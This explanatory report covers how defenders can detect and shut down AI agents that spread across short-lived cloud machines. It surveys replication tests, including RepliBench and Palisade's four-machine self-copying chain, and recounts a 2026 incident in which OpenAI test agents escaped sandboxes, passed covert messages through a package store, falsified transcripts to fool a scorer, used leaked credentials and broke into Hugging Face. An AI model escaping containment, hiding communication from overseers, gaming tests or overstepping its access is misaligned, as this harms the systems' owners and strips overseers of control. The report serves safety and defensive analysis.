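# Detecting and shutting down AI agents that spread across disposable cloud machines

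## What does it mean for an agent to spread across disposable machines?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, browse the web, send messages and spend money. Most agents act through computers owned by cloud companies, which rent out machines that can start in a second and be deleted a few minutes later. An agent that misbehaves, or that a criminal directs, can therefore work from a long series of short-lived machines. Finding and stopping such an agent falls to the companies that rent out the machines, the company that runs the model, and whoever the agent is attacking.

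Suppose an agent has a key to an account with a cloud company. At 14:02 it orders a container, a small self-contained computing environment, and uses it to probe a retailer's website for weaknesses. At 14:11 it saves its notes on a public text-sharing site and deletes the container. A minute later it starts another container with a second cloud company, reads the notes and continues probing. At 14:40 the retailer's security analyst notices the probes and looks up the address they came from, but by then the address is either unused or assigned to a different customer.

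### Machines made to be thrown away

An instance is one running unit of rented computing, such as a virtual machine or a container. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a whole computer, with its own operating system. A container packages a program with the files it needs but shares the operating system of the machine it runs on, so it starts faster. With a serverless function, the customer supplies code without managing a machine, and the provider finds somewhere to run it each time a request arrives. A sandbox is any isolated environment for running untrusted code or an agent, often a container or a virtual machine. Ephemeral compute means any of these that customers create on demand and destroy soon after.

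The provider's control plane is the management system that carries out every order to create, change or delete an instance and records which account it came from. The first container in the example is gone by 14:11, but the control plane has recorded the orders to create and delete it, both from the same account.

Ordinary customers also use machines this way. A shop adds machines for the lunchtime rush and drops them afterwards. A software team runs each round of tests in a fresh container so that leftovers from the last round cannot affect the result. In 2019 Sysdig, a company that sells container security, looked at more than 2 million of its customers' containers over five days and found that half lasted less than five minutes, according to Red Hat Developer's *4 container usage takeaways from the 2019 sysdig report* (2019). By 2025, 60% lived for one minute or less, according to Sysdig's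 founder, Loris Degioanni, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Sysdig*. Both figures are Sysdig's counts of its own customers' containers, and Red Hat Developer pointed out that those customers may have more experience with containers than most firms. Sysdig's *2025 Cloud-Native Security and Usage Report* (2025) explains that such workloads last only long enough to finish their task. On these figures, the nine-minute container in the example lasted longer than most.

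Legitimate agents also run on disposable machines. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes sandboxes from outside companies that its customers' agents can use. Modal, one of these companies, starts a sandbox in under a second. Daytona, another, offers sandboxes that can run for a short burst or for hours, and users can pause them and later restore them intact. A rule that flagged every short-lived machine running an agent would therefore mostly flag paying customers.

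### Where the agent is

It is tempting to picture the agent as living inside the container. Usually it does not. Redwood Research's *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research* separates three jobs that almost always fall to different computers:

- An inference server holds the model weights, the files of numbers that make up the trained model, and runs the model to produce its next output. Engineers call this running inference.
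- A scaffold server runs the ordinary software that connects the model to its tools and memory. This software, the scaffold, is what turns a model into an agent. Some engineers call it a harness.
- An execution server is the machine on which the agent's commands take effect.

The three work in a loop. The scaffold sends the model a description of the task and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns text, which may contain a command. The scaffold extracts the command, passes it to the execution server, adds the result to the record and sends the updated record back to the model. Each new decision needs another round of inference, so the agent stops acting when inference stops.

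In the example, the container is only an execution server. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, warns that the phrase "the machine that the AI agent is running on" is ambiguous for this reason. It gives the case of a Claude agent working on someone's laptop. The commands run on the laptop, but the inference happens in Anthropic's datacenter, so the agent has no better route to its own weights than any outside hacker.

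Anthropic's engineers built a commercial service on this separation. *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the model and its scaffold the "brain" and the sandboxes the "hands". The service stores a log of each session separately from both. In the first version, everything shared one container, so the session was lost when the container failed. In the later version, the model receives a container failure as a tool error and can request a new container. The scaffold can also be replaced, because a new copy can read the log and resume from the last event. The engineers wanted reliability and speed, not evasion, and the typical wait before a session's first output fell by roughly 60%. But an agent built this way is also designed to recover if a defender deletes its container, because the deletion is the same kind of fault as an accidental failure.

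Redwood Research notes that some small set-ups instead put the scaffold on the same machine that executes the commands. Deleting that machine stops the agent, at least until another copy picks up the notes.

Deleting a machine does not remove what the agent keeps elsewhere and will need again. Some of these things are shared dependencies, which many copies or many machines need and one party can cut off. In the example, they include a credential for the model service, a cloud account with a means of payment, and the page on the text-sharing site. Real agents have had similar needs. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) recounts that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes used a single message board in the Hugging Face intrusion of 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute ran 122 tests on seven models and found actions outside the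 intended scope in 10 of the tests. Scientific American reported that these actions included leaving behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse.

A shared dependency helps a defender only to the extent that the agent has trouble replacing it. The agent can copy a page of notes to another site in seconds. Setting up another cloud account with a working payment card takes more effort. There may be no substitute for access to a leading model that only one company serves, so it matters a great deal where the inference happens.

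### Three cases

An agent that spreads across disposable machines can stand in one of three positions:

- Case (a): the model runs on the servers of its developer, or of another company that offers it as a service, and the agent scatters only its actions.
- Case (b): the agent runs the model itself on machines that it rents, using weights that someone has stolen or that a developer has openly published.
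- Case (c): the agent runs stolen or openly published weights on machines that it has hijacked from their owners.

In case (a), the company that serves the model can stop the agent by revoking a key, closing an account or taking the model offline. Every machine the agent is using then goes idle at once, whichever cloud company owns it. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, said in a discussion published by AIhub (2026) that an agent that has to call out to a language model gives defenders "a point of control", because someone can shut down its access. Cloud companies can help by suspending accounts, but each can reach only its own machines.

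The switch works only if the company knows which requests to refuse. A commenter on the LessWrong post *but have the weights left the server* described how an agent could exploit this without touching its weights, by copying its scaffold to an outside machine and using stolen credentials to run more copies of the model on the developer's own servers. Such an agent is still in case (a), and the developer can still stop it, but must first find every stolen key while the agent looks for new ones. To guard against a related danger, Anthropic keeps an agent's access tokens where code in the sandbox cannot reach them, because an attacker who obtains the tokens can start new, unrestricted sessions and hand work to them. Several companies may also offer the same openly published model, so an agent that loses access through one company can try another.

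In case (b) the model's developer cannot switch the agent off. Whoever rents it the hardware can stop it, and so, to a lesser degree, can whoever handles its payments. A cloud company can suspend accounts and delete instances only on its own systems, so an agent with accounts at three providers keeps running until all three have acted. Large models generally need specialised processors, and fewer companies offer these than offer ordinary containers, which limits where the agent can run. Stealing the weights is also hard. Redwood Research points out that a developer can limit how much data leaves its network, and that an agent would need a server ready to receive the files. Neither obstacle applies if the weights are openly published. Researchers test in controlled environments whether today's agents, once they have the weights, could set up and sustain copies of themselves.

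With hijacked machines, case (c), there is no customer account to close. Each machine's owner could clean it but probably doesn't know that anything is wrong. Network operators can disconnect infected machines. Police or security companies can try to shut down any channel the copies use to coordinate, as they have done for two decades with botnets, the sets of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. If the copies share no such channel or other dependency, nobody can stop them all with a single action.

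Investigators may not know at first whether the model's weights have left the developer's servers. After the Hugging Face intrusion, *but have the weights left the server* called on OpenAI to demonstrate that no copy of its model was running on somebody else's computer. Several commenters thought a copy unlikely, because developers keep weights on separate servers that are better guarded than the ones where agents run code. One who agreed said OpenAI still had to prove that no copy existed. That seems right, because revoking access can stop the agent if the weights have stayed put, but the developer can't stop it alone if they have left.

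### Why deleting one machine achieves little

Computer security has established terms for the stages of responding to an intrusion. The current US guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues), follows the broader cybersecurity framework of its publisher, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Practitioners still widely refer to the phases in the previous edition. Portland State University's *Incident Response* summarises them: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and learning from the incident.

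Detection means noticing the activity and working out how far it extends. Attribution means establishing who or what is behind it, including which account, which agent and which company's model. Containment means stopping further spread and harm before anyone has found and removed every trace. Eradication means removing every foothold, copy and credential from which the activity could restart.

Suppose the first cloud company in the example reacts extremely quickly and deletes the container at 14:05. The scaffold, which runs elsewhere, receives an error. The model requests a new container, and the probing resumes by 14:06 with a few minutes' work lost. If the company suspends the whole account instead, it stops the agent on its own machines, but the agent moves to the second cloud company earlier than it otherwise would have. Only the company that serves the model can halt the work at both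 cloud companies with one decision, and nobody has alerted it yet.

Attribution, or working out whose agent it is, is difficult because the evidence is split among several companies. The retailer has an IP address. The first cloud company can match that address and the time to an account, though perhaps one in a false name. The text-sharing site has a page of notes, and the model company has a stream of requests that may look like ordinary programming. In the AIhub discussion, Dietterich said the underlying problem is that agents have no identities of their own and "just carry around API keys", the secret strings a program presents to a service to show that it may use it. A key leads to the account that obtained it, so a stolen key leads to the victim. He wants every agent to carry a cryptographic identity, so that defenders can tell whose it is and shut it down.

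Even after the model company revokes the key, the page of notes is still public and the account with the second cloud company is still open. Another copy of the agent with a different key could read the notes and continue. Eradicating the agent would mean removing the notes, the account and any other copies, and attempts to do so can fail for a very long time. Dietterich believes some old computer viruses still survive on ageing internet-connected hardware that nobody has retired, although newer computers are immune to them.

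### Breaking in, breaking out and escaping

News coverage tends to call all of this "rogue AI". Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes between breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Sourbut worries that without these distinctions people talk past each other, overreacting to some things and underreacting to others. Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to somebody's system, by technical means or by trickery, as human criminals do every day. Breaking out means that an agent leaves the environment that was supposed to hold it.

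Sourbut counts only breaking in and breaking out as something AI systems have already done, while full escape and insider infiltration "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby". The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion broke out of OpenAI's sandbox and then broke into other companies' systems. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #78* that Anthropic's models had also escaped internal testing and hacked companies.

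His types describe what an agent has done, while cases (a) to (c) describe who can still stop it, so the types don't correspond exactly to the cases. An agent that breaks out of a sandbox gains new machines to act from, but its inference stays where it was, so it is still in case (a) and its developer can still cut it off. Full escape, taken literally, would put the agent beyond the developer's reach, as in cases (b) and (c). Insider infiltration seems closest to a scenario in Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, in which a model starts an unauthorised agent that lacks the developer's safety measures. If that happened inside the developer's own datacenter, the developer would own all the hardware and could stop the agent at once if it knew the agent was there.

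## Can today's AI agents copy themselves and keep running?

In 2023 the best AI agents could not come close to setting up copies of themselves on new machines. In May 2026 researchers reported that an agent running a freely downloadable model had copied itself onto three more machines, one after another, in under three hours and with no human help after the first instruction. The researchers had made each machine easy to break into, and nobody was trying to stop the agent. Full autonomous replication is harder because the agent must also obtain its own resources and keep its copies running without human help.

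### The first tests

The evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a US non-profit, made an early attempt to measure this ability in 2023. The team later became a separate organisation, METR. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues set a demanding threshold. A system had to be able to make money, use it to buy computing power, install its own weights and scaffold on new systems, and adapt when something failed. They did not require the system to steal its own weights, because somebody else might leak or steal them first.

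The team built four agents from versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave each the same 12 tasks. The easiest included searching a file system for a password and listing the BBC's most-read stories. Some were closer to replication, such as installing an open model on a rented Amazon server or setting an agent to restart with its machine. The hardest included a phishing attack on a student who had agreed to take part. A human overseer intercepted emails to real people. The overseer also overrode the models' refusals, because the team wanted to test the agents' abilities rather than their willingness.

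The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often produced a plausible plan and carried out many of its steps, then got stuck when something went wrong. In the phishing task, one agent researched the wrong person, who had the same name as the student, and built an unconvincing imitation of the university's login page. It then tried to sign up for web hosting with a made-up email address, although the researchers had given it a working one. Another agent, which had to keep its own scaffold running, guessed wrongly where the scaffold was stored. While testing its work, it issued a command that would have shut down the real scaffold if it had been on that machine.

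Kinniment and colleagues judged these tasks considerably easier than replicating in the wild, so they concluded that the agents were far from capable of it. They did not extend that conclusion to the next generation of models, because better scaffolds or a little more training could change the result. As a small example, the released version of GPT-4 completed three more tasks than an earlier version with less training. Progress was slow at first. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 0% on the company's own replication tasks over 100 trials, although OpenAI noted that it completed some of the steps.

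### Breaking replication into parts

A far more detailed set of tests, AISI's *RepliBench*, followed in April 2025. AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute. Its researchers started from a successful replication and worked backwards, asking what an agent would need to be able to do, until they reached abilities small enough to test. They sorted these into four domains:

- Obtaining resources: getting the money or computing power to run new copies. One task is to open an account with a cloud company, and another is to get past an identity check with a forged document.
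- Obtaining weights: copying a model's weights off a server, against security measures of varying strength.
- Replicating onto compute: installing a working copy on a new machine. In the most demanding task the copy must then be able to do the same thing again.
- Persistence: keeping access to the new machines and staying out of human control. One task is to build a command-and-control system, the channel through which scattered machines receive instructions and return results.

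The four domains contain 20 task families. AISI's announcement gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in its text and 86 in a diagram caption. All the tasks ran inside a sandbox, and where possible the researchers simulated outside services, such as cloud companies and payment processors.

AISI reported the results as pass@10, the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, pass@10 equals 1 − (1 − *p*)^10, so a score of 50% requires a success rate of only about 7% per attempt. Pass@10 is a good way to test whether an ability exists, but it is a generous forecast because some attempts are much easier to repeat than others. An agent can fill in a sign-up form ten times, but it may not get a second chance to steal weights. Anthropic expects that its monitoring would probably notice a failed theft and give the company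 time to add protections.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the seven models in the first round, had a pass@10 above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families, and in 9 of the 20 on the hardest versions of the tasks. Models did well where the interface was clear, such as renting a suitable machine from a cloud company's website or sending cryptocurrency. They also persuaded some simulated people to give them money. But every model failed the identity check, often by drawing a crude ID card out of simple shapes. Models also struggled to get weights past the more realistic defences and to set up agents that would keep running.

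Models may have been able to do some of the tasks they failed. AISI saw models report a task as finished without having done anything, skip parts that seemed ethically dubious, and refuse to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated. A low score can therefore understate a model's ability.

Scores then rose quickly. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of the 20 evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. These are overall success rates rather than counts of families passed, so they can't be compared directly with the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models were still best at obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at installing themselves on new machines and staying there.

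That weakness matters more than an average suggests, because an agent must complete every stage to replicate. An agent with a 50% chance at each of four stages, and no retries, would complete all four about one time in sixteen. AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, where they would have to complete the whole sequence undetected. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate outside the laboratory, or that it would try to.

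### A chain of copies

RepliBench tests the parts of self-replication separately. Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, combined several of them in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). Its researchers told agents to break into a second machine, copy a model and its scaffold onto it, and start the copy. Earlier researchers had instead given the agent access to the destination machine. In one such experiment, which Air and colleagues cite, an agent succeeded 70% of the time.

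Palisade ran most of the experiments on a closed network inside its own servers. One container held the agent, and another held a web application with a single planted weakness, which belonged to one of four classes common in real software. The second container also had the specialised processors (GPUs) that a large model needs. An intruder who got into the application could reach stored passwords for the machine. A run counted as a success when the new copy of the model answered a request.

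Four of the models were versions of Qwen, whose weights are public, and these agents copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models run only on their developers' servers, so Air and colleagues had them install a copy of Qwen instead.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
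| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |

The 81% rate for Claude Opus 4.6 measures how often Claude could break in and set up a different, much weaker model. In a real attack, the new agent would run on Qwen, and Claude itself would still be on Anthropic's servers. Only the Qwen rates measure self-replication in the strict sense. Comparisons between the two groups are rough because they had different scaffolds and each rate is based on a few dozen runs.

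The agents mostly failed after they had broken in. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but transferred the weights in only 8 and produced 2 working copies. Opus 4.5 usually transferred the weights but rarely got the copied model to answer. Opus 4.6 improved mostly at this last stage. The larger Qwen model took full control in 30 of the 47 runs it did not refuse, and most of its failures came afterwards, when it handed the copying to a second agent. Air and colleagues attribute the late failures mainly to transfers that timed out and to agents running out of context, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once. Better scaffolds can ease both problems, so these problems are unlikely to hold agents back for long.

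Refusals gave uneven protection. GPT-5.4 refused more than half of its runs. The larger Qwen model refused 62% of its runs against the first target, none against the second and 78% at the third stage. The wording of the request also affected refusals. Anyone who has the weights of an openly published model can also train it to stop refusing.

Air and colleagues then tested whether a copy could make further copies. They saved the machine that a successful agent had set up and started a new run from it against a fresh target. Excluding refusals, the larger Qwen model produced a working copy in 9% of runs at the second step and 6% at the third. For the final demonstration, they rented four ordinary virtual machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on the first machine, and left it alone. It broke into the second machine, installed itself and passed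 on the instruction. Each new copy repeated the process until the model was running on all four machines, which took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then ended the experiment.

That run shows that a chain is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often one would succeed. If each step had worked at the one-in-three rate from the laboratory runs, three successes in a row would happen about 4% of the time. The agents also did not have to look for victims, because the researchers had arranged for the next machine to appear under the same name at every step.

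### Easy targets and heavy traffic

Outside experts accepted the result but doubted that it would carry over to real networks. Landymore, in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, relayed two objections that Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, had made to the Guardian. O'Reilly compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and thought the outcome would look far less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. He also thought an intruder who sent 100 gigabytes through a company's network after every break-in would be easy to notice.

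Air and colleagues largely agree with him about the targets. They say that the applications lacked the defences a real deployment would have, such as firewalls and intrusion detection, and that real applications rarely leave a machine's passwords so easy to reach. They respond that their contribution concerns what happens after a break-in, and that hacking ability is advancing separately. They also identify what is probably the main obstacle outside tests, finding machines that have suitable GPUs, accept connections from the internet and are weak enough for these models to break into. Few internet-facing servers have such GPUs.

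They disagree more about the traffic. The larger Qwen model's weights come to about 119 gigabytes. Air and colleagues accept that the transfer, the scanning and the sudden load on the processors are all visible, but argue that large model files and new inference servers are routine in organisations that work on machine learning. They add that the copies varied in how they moved the files and set themselves up, which makes it harder to write one rule that catches them all. In some runs the agent did not send the weights between machines but downloaded them from Hugging Face, the public site where developers share models, as thousands of engineers do every day.

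Both sides have a point, because whether a transfer of this size would be noticed depends on the victim. It should stand out in an ordinary office network, but few machines there could run the copy. Such transfers look normal in places with enough GPUs, although the owners also have good reason to notice when expensive processors are busy with work that nobody ordered.

Air and colleagues add that each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. The 10-day figure covers intrusions in general, including those by skilled people who work quietly, so it gives little idea of how fast a company would spot something as conspicuous as an agent copying itself. The replication time is more useful to defenders, because it means that an agent could make several copies during an investigation that lasts an afternoon.

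Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more concerned about people using AI than about AI acting alone. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, described the system as "a worm with a planner attached". A worm is a program that spreads by itself from computer to computer. Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, thought a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly copy itself for now, given the hardware it needs. He expected criminals to use agents to speed up familiar kinds of attack. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, was more pessimistic, and told the Guardian that the world is fast approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI.

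Hardware requirements make it much harder for the strongest models to copy themselves than for other models. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single data-centre GPU, which Air and colleagues estimate costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent. They expect models of its size to fit on high-end consumer cards. Using outside data, AISI estimated that the best openly available models were four to eight months behind the best proprietary ones at the end of 2025. On those figures, an ability that appears first in a proprietary model could be available to anyone with a rented GPU within a year.

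### What the developers report

Developers now give replication less weight when deciding whether to release a model. Air and colleagues recount that Anthropic first listed replication in its safety policy as a trigger for stronger safeguards, then downgraded it in 2024 and removed it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved replication from the risks it tracks before a release to a research category. Replication is also not one of the four main risk domains in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which include cybersecurity and automated machine-learning research.

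The developers' recent statements therefore tend to be judgements about risk rather than scores. In April 2026 Anthropic assessed whether its Claude Mythos Preview model could copy weights to an outside server and support itself there by buying or stealing computing power. Anthropic judged that getting the weights out undetected would take considerable planning and knowledge of the company's systems. Supporting itself without being detected would take sustained effort at complex tasks that Anthropic called "likely near or beyond the limits" of the model's abilities. The company had also found no hidden goals that would lead the model to try.

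METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* reached a similar conclusion about a related danger, rogue deployments of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. In a passage quoted by Futurism, METR judged that agents of that period could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from a company that was actively investigating. This leaves open how long a small deployment could last before anyone had a reason to investigate.

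These judgements are already becoming outdated. Anthropic later released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which had stronger hacking abilities than any of its earlier models. When it introduced them, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from very low to low. It cited recent incidents during cybersecurity tests as the reason, and did not cite any new ability to replicate.

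More recently, after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the targets it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI applies in its products, did so 48% of the time, and OpenAI reports 0% for GPT-6 Astra. A model that stays within its permitted scope is less likely to copy itself on its own initiative, but the test doesn't measure whether it could do so if told to, as Palisade's agents were.

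Evidence on whether models would try to copy themselves without such an instruction is mixed. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts by December 2025. However, Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which more than half of the tested models tried to copy themselves when they controlled a cluster of machines and came under operational pressure. Live Science also mentions an experimental agent, described by researchers linked with the Chinese company Alibaba, that broke out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. The agent was not copying itself, but it was taking computing power it had not been given, which any replicating agent would need to do.

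### Copying the scaffold alone

All of Palisade's copies carried a full set of model weights, but an agent can also copy only its scaffold and have each copy send requests to the same hosted model. Each copy needs the scaffold, a record of the task so far, and a credential that the model service will accept. Because the weights stay on the developer's servers, the agent doesn't have to get past the defences around them, and the new machine doesn't need a GPU.

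The agents that Kinniment and colleagues built in 2023 already consisted of a scaffold that called a model through OpenAI's or Anthropic's service. One of the agents' 12 tasks was to write a new agent of the same kind. This is a modest programming job, and models have become much better at such jobs. AISI found that in late 2023 the best models almost never completed software tasks that take a person an hour or more, but by mid-2025 they completed over 40% of them.

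Scaffold-only copying also suits disposable machines far better, because a scaffold is small enough to start almost as soon as its container does. Palisade's agents needed 30 to 60 minutes for each copy, while most of the containers Sysdig counted in 2025 lasted a minute or less.

Inside the developer's own company, a scaffold-only copy may be harder to notice than a complete one. In its assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered a rogue agent that runs on the company's systems for a sustained period, either as a complete instance with its own chips or as a client with privileged access to the model. Many employees do work that could lead them to notice chips running without permission, but Anthropic thought only a moderate number would be in a position to notice a large volume of unwanted requests.

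However many copies there are, they all remain in case (a). They depend on a company that handles every request and can record it, bill somebody for it and refuse the next one. Palisade's Qwen copies did not have this weakness, because each ran its own inference.

### What the tests leave out

The 2023 tests were more realistic than later ones in one respect, because some of the agents worked on the live web and ran into its defences. A security check blocked one agent from a hosting company, and another met a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs, and never completed its task. RepliBench replaced such services with simulations where it could, for good safety reasons. Its cloud sign-up includes simulated email and text-message verification, and an identity check that AISI describes as simple. AISI expected agents to score much better on that check as image generators improved.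 Real companies can also combine such checks with payment history and other signs of fraud, and can change them when somebody gets through.

After passing the checks, an agent that rents its machines has to keep paying for them. Even the cheapest of Palisade's set-ups would cost roughly $24 to $48 a day for each copy, and the agent would have to earn or steal that money without drawing attention to the account that receives it. Palisade's agents did not have to pay for anything. No provider suspended their account over an abuse complaint, and no security staff were watching the machines they attacked.

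The experiments also didn't last long enough to test persistence. Palisade's chain ran for less than three hours, and the researchers never deleted a copy to see whether the others would replace it. In 2024, METR identified agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct kind of threat. Anthropic doubted that Mythos Preview could act coherently and covertly over several months, roughly as long as a self-sustaining agent would have to survive.

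Other omissions make the results look too reassuring. Air and colleagues did not train any model for replication or tune the scaffolds to particular models, and a determined group could do both. The tests also leave out human accomplices. A criminal could open the cloud accounts, pass the identity checks in person and pay for the GPUs, so the agent would not need to break into anything to start its first copies.

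## What happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes, reached the internet and spent three days inside the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI had given them hacking exercises to measure what its models could do, and the agents went to Hugging Face for help cheating on them. OpenAI did not find out that its agents were responsible until a week after Hugging Face locked them out.

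The fullest accounts are OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR investigators and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. The transcripts were too long to read in full, so the investigators left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR warns that the model made errors and may have described the agents too charitably. METR's inquiry covered events only up to 13 July, so the account of later events inside OpenAI comes mostly from OpenAI.

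### Messages between isolated agents

OpenAI meant to isolate the sandboxes from one another and, for many tasks, from the internet. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from an internal copy of Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. Many sandboxes accessed this store with the same credential.

On 8 May an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on Google Drive files it could not open. It attacked the package store to try to reach the internet. The attack failed but left a file behind. Four days later another agent, whose task also depended on a missing file, wrote a note into the store asking any agent that had the file to upload it. By 13 May other agents were finding such notes and adding their own. They didn't need to hack the store to do this, because the shared credential already allowed them to write files.

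By 26 May agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the package store, partly by using tips from this improvised message board. At about the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and noticed agents getting onto the internet without permission. OpenAI let the evaluation run, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On 26 May, agents in an unrelated project used leaked Hugging Face credentials to set up a relay on Hugging Face's own site. OpenAI has found no link between this relay and the July attack, but agents were already using other people's Hugging Face accounts more than six weeks before the attack.

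In June, OpenAI began training a new experimental model that it wanted to be highly persistent. The model could read messages left by earlier models, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the package store. The next day a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones succeed. Responders traced the sweep to a run of ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. They also found that agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

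This missed warning is the hardest to excuse because the responders had correctly identified what the agents were doing. Stopping that run would not have protected Hugging Face, since the agents that attacked it started in July. But it might have led someone to ask, before OpenAI launched thousands more agents, why supposedly isolated agents were talking to each other.

### The outage and the restart

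Late on 4 July the agents' activity overwhelmed the package store and it stopped working. On 5 July responders found unauthorised storage areas, add-ons that could run commands, and an administrator account that no employee had created. They took the store offline, kept a copy of its contents and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July they had started a rebuilt store without the old messages, removed the shared credential from new work and blocked the routes the agents had used. They also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory.

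These were sensible repairs to a compromised server. However, OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet know about the message board or realise why communication between agents mattered. They closed the holes the agents had used, but the new agents would still have the same kind of impossible tasks and share a package store.

OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July and launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks, many of which ran for several days. The earliest runs that METR studied began at about 21:00 that evening (all times are UTC). By 00:06 on 8 July, agents had reached an outside website. By 16:01 they were exchanging messages again, this time by writing them as the names of folders they created in the package store.

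The experimental model had trained while the earlier board existed, and deleting the old messages had not removed what it had learned. OpenAI later found that serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply during one of its training runs. Mowshowitz's blog post on the incident, *What Happened*, calls the decision to let the models carry on training after the clean-up "utterly insane". OpenAI is milder, accepting that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered a response sooner.

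### Why the agents wanted to cheat

ExploitGym has 898 tasks. In each one, the agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI had switched off the filters its products use to block hacking, to see the models' full abilities.

Some of the tasks are probably impossible, because the weakness is too slight for anyone to reach the flag. OpenAI's models have never solved 198 of the tasks (22%), and this group accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the agents concluded that some tasks could not be solved, and that this appears to have motivated them to cheat.

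At about 23:00 on 8 July, an agent with one of these tasks posted a request for ideas, which started what became the main board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR estimates that the experimental model powered about 95% of the agents in the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

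Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which gave them a way to produce the right answer to any task. They held back from using it because they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check the record of their work and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They spent days looking for ways to fool this check, and some learned to falsify parts of their own transcripts. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have had a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had.

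The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search. Agents hoped that Hugging Face held records of earlier test runs, or even the scorer's source code. Hugging Face concluded that they had come to steal the solutions, in a summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). METR had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when recruitment peaked. The model classified about 60% as mainly wanting to understand the scorer, and about 30% as mainly wanting solutions or other agents' records. METR did not check these labels carefully, and the two motives were often hard to tell apart. METR's explanation is still more convincing than Hugging Face's, because many agents had already decided that their tasks had no solution to steal.

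### Three days inside Hugging Face

The agents first needed a better base outside OpenAI. On 9 July they took over an environment that a customer of the sandbox provider Modal was using to run a similar hacking test called CyberGym. The next day an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the board.

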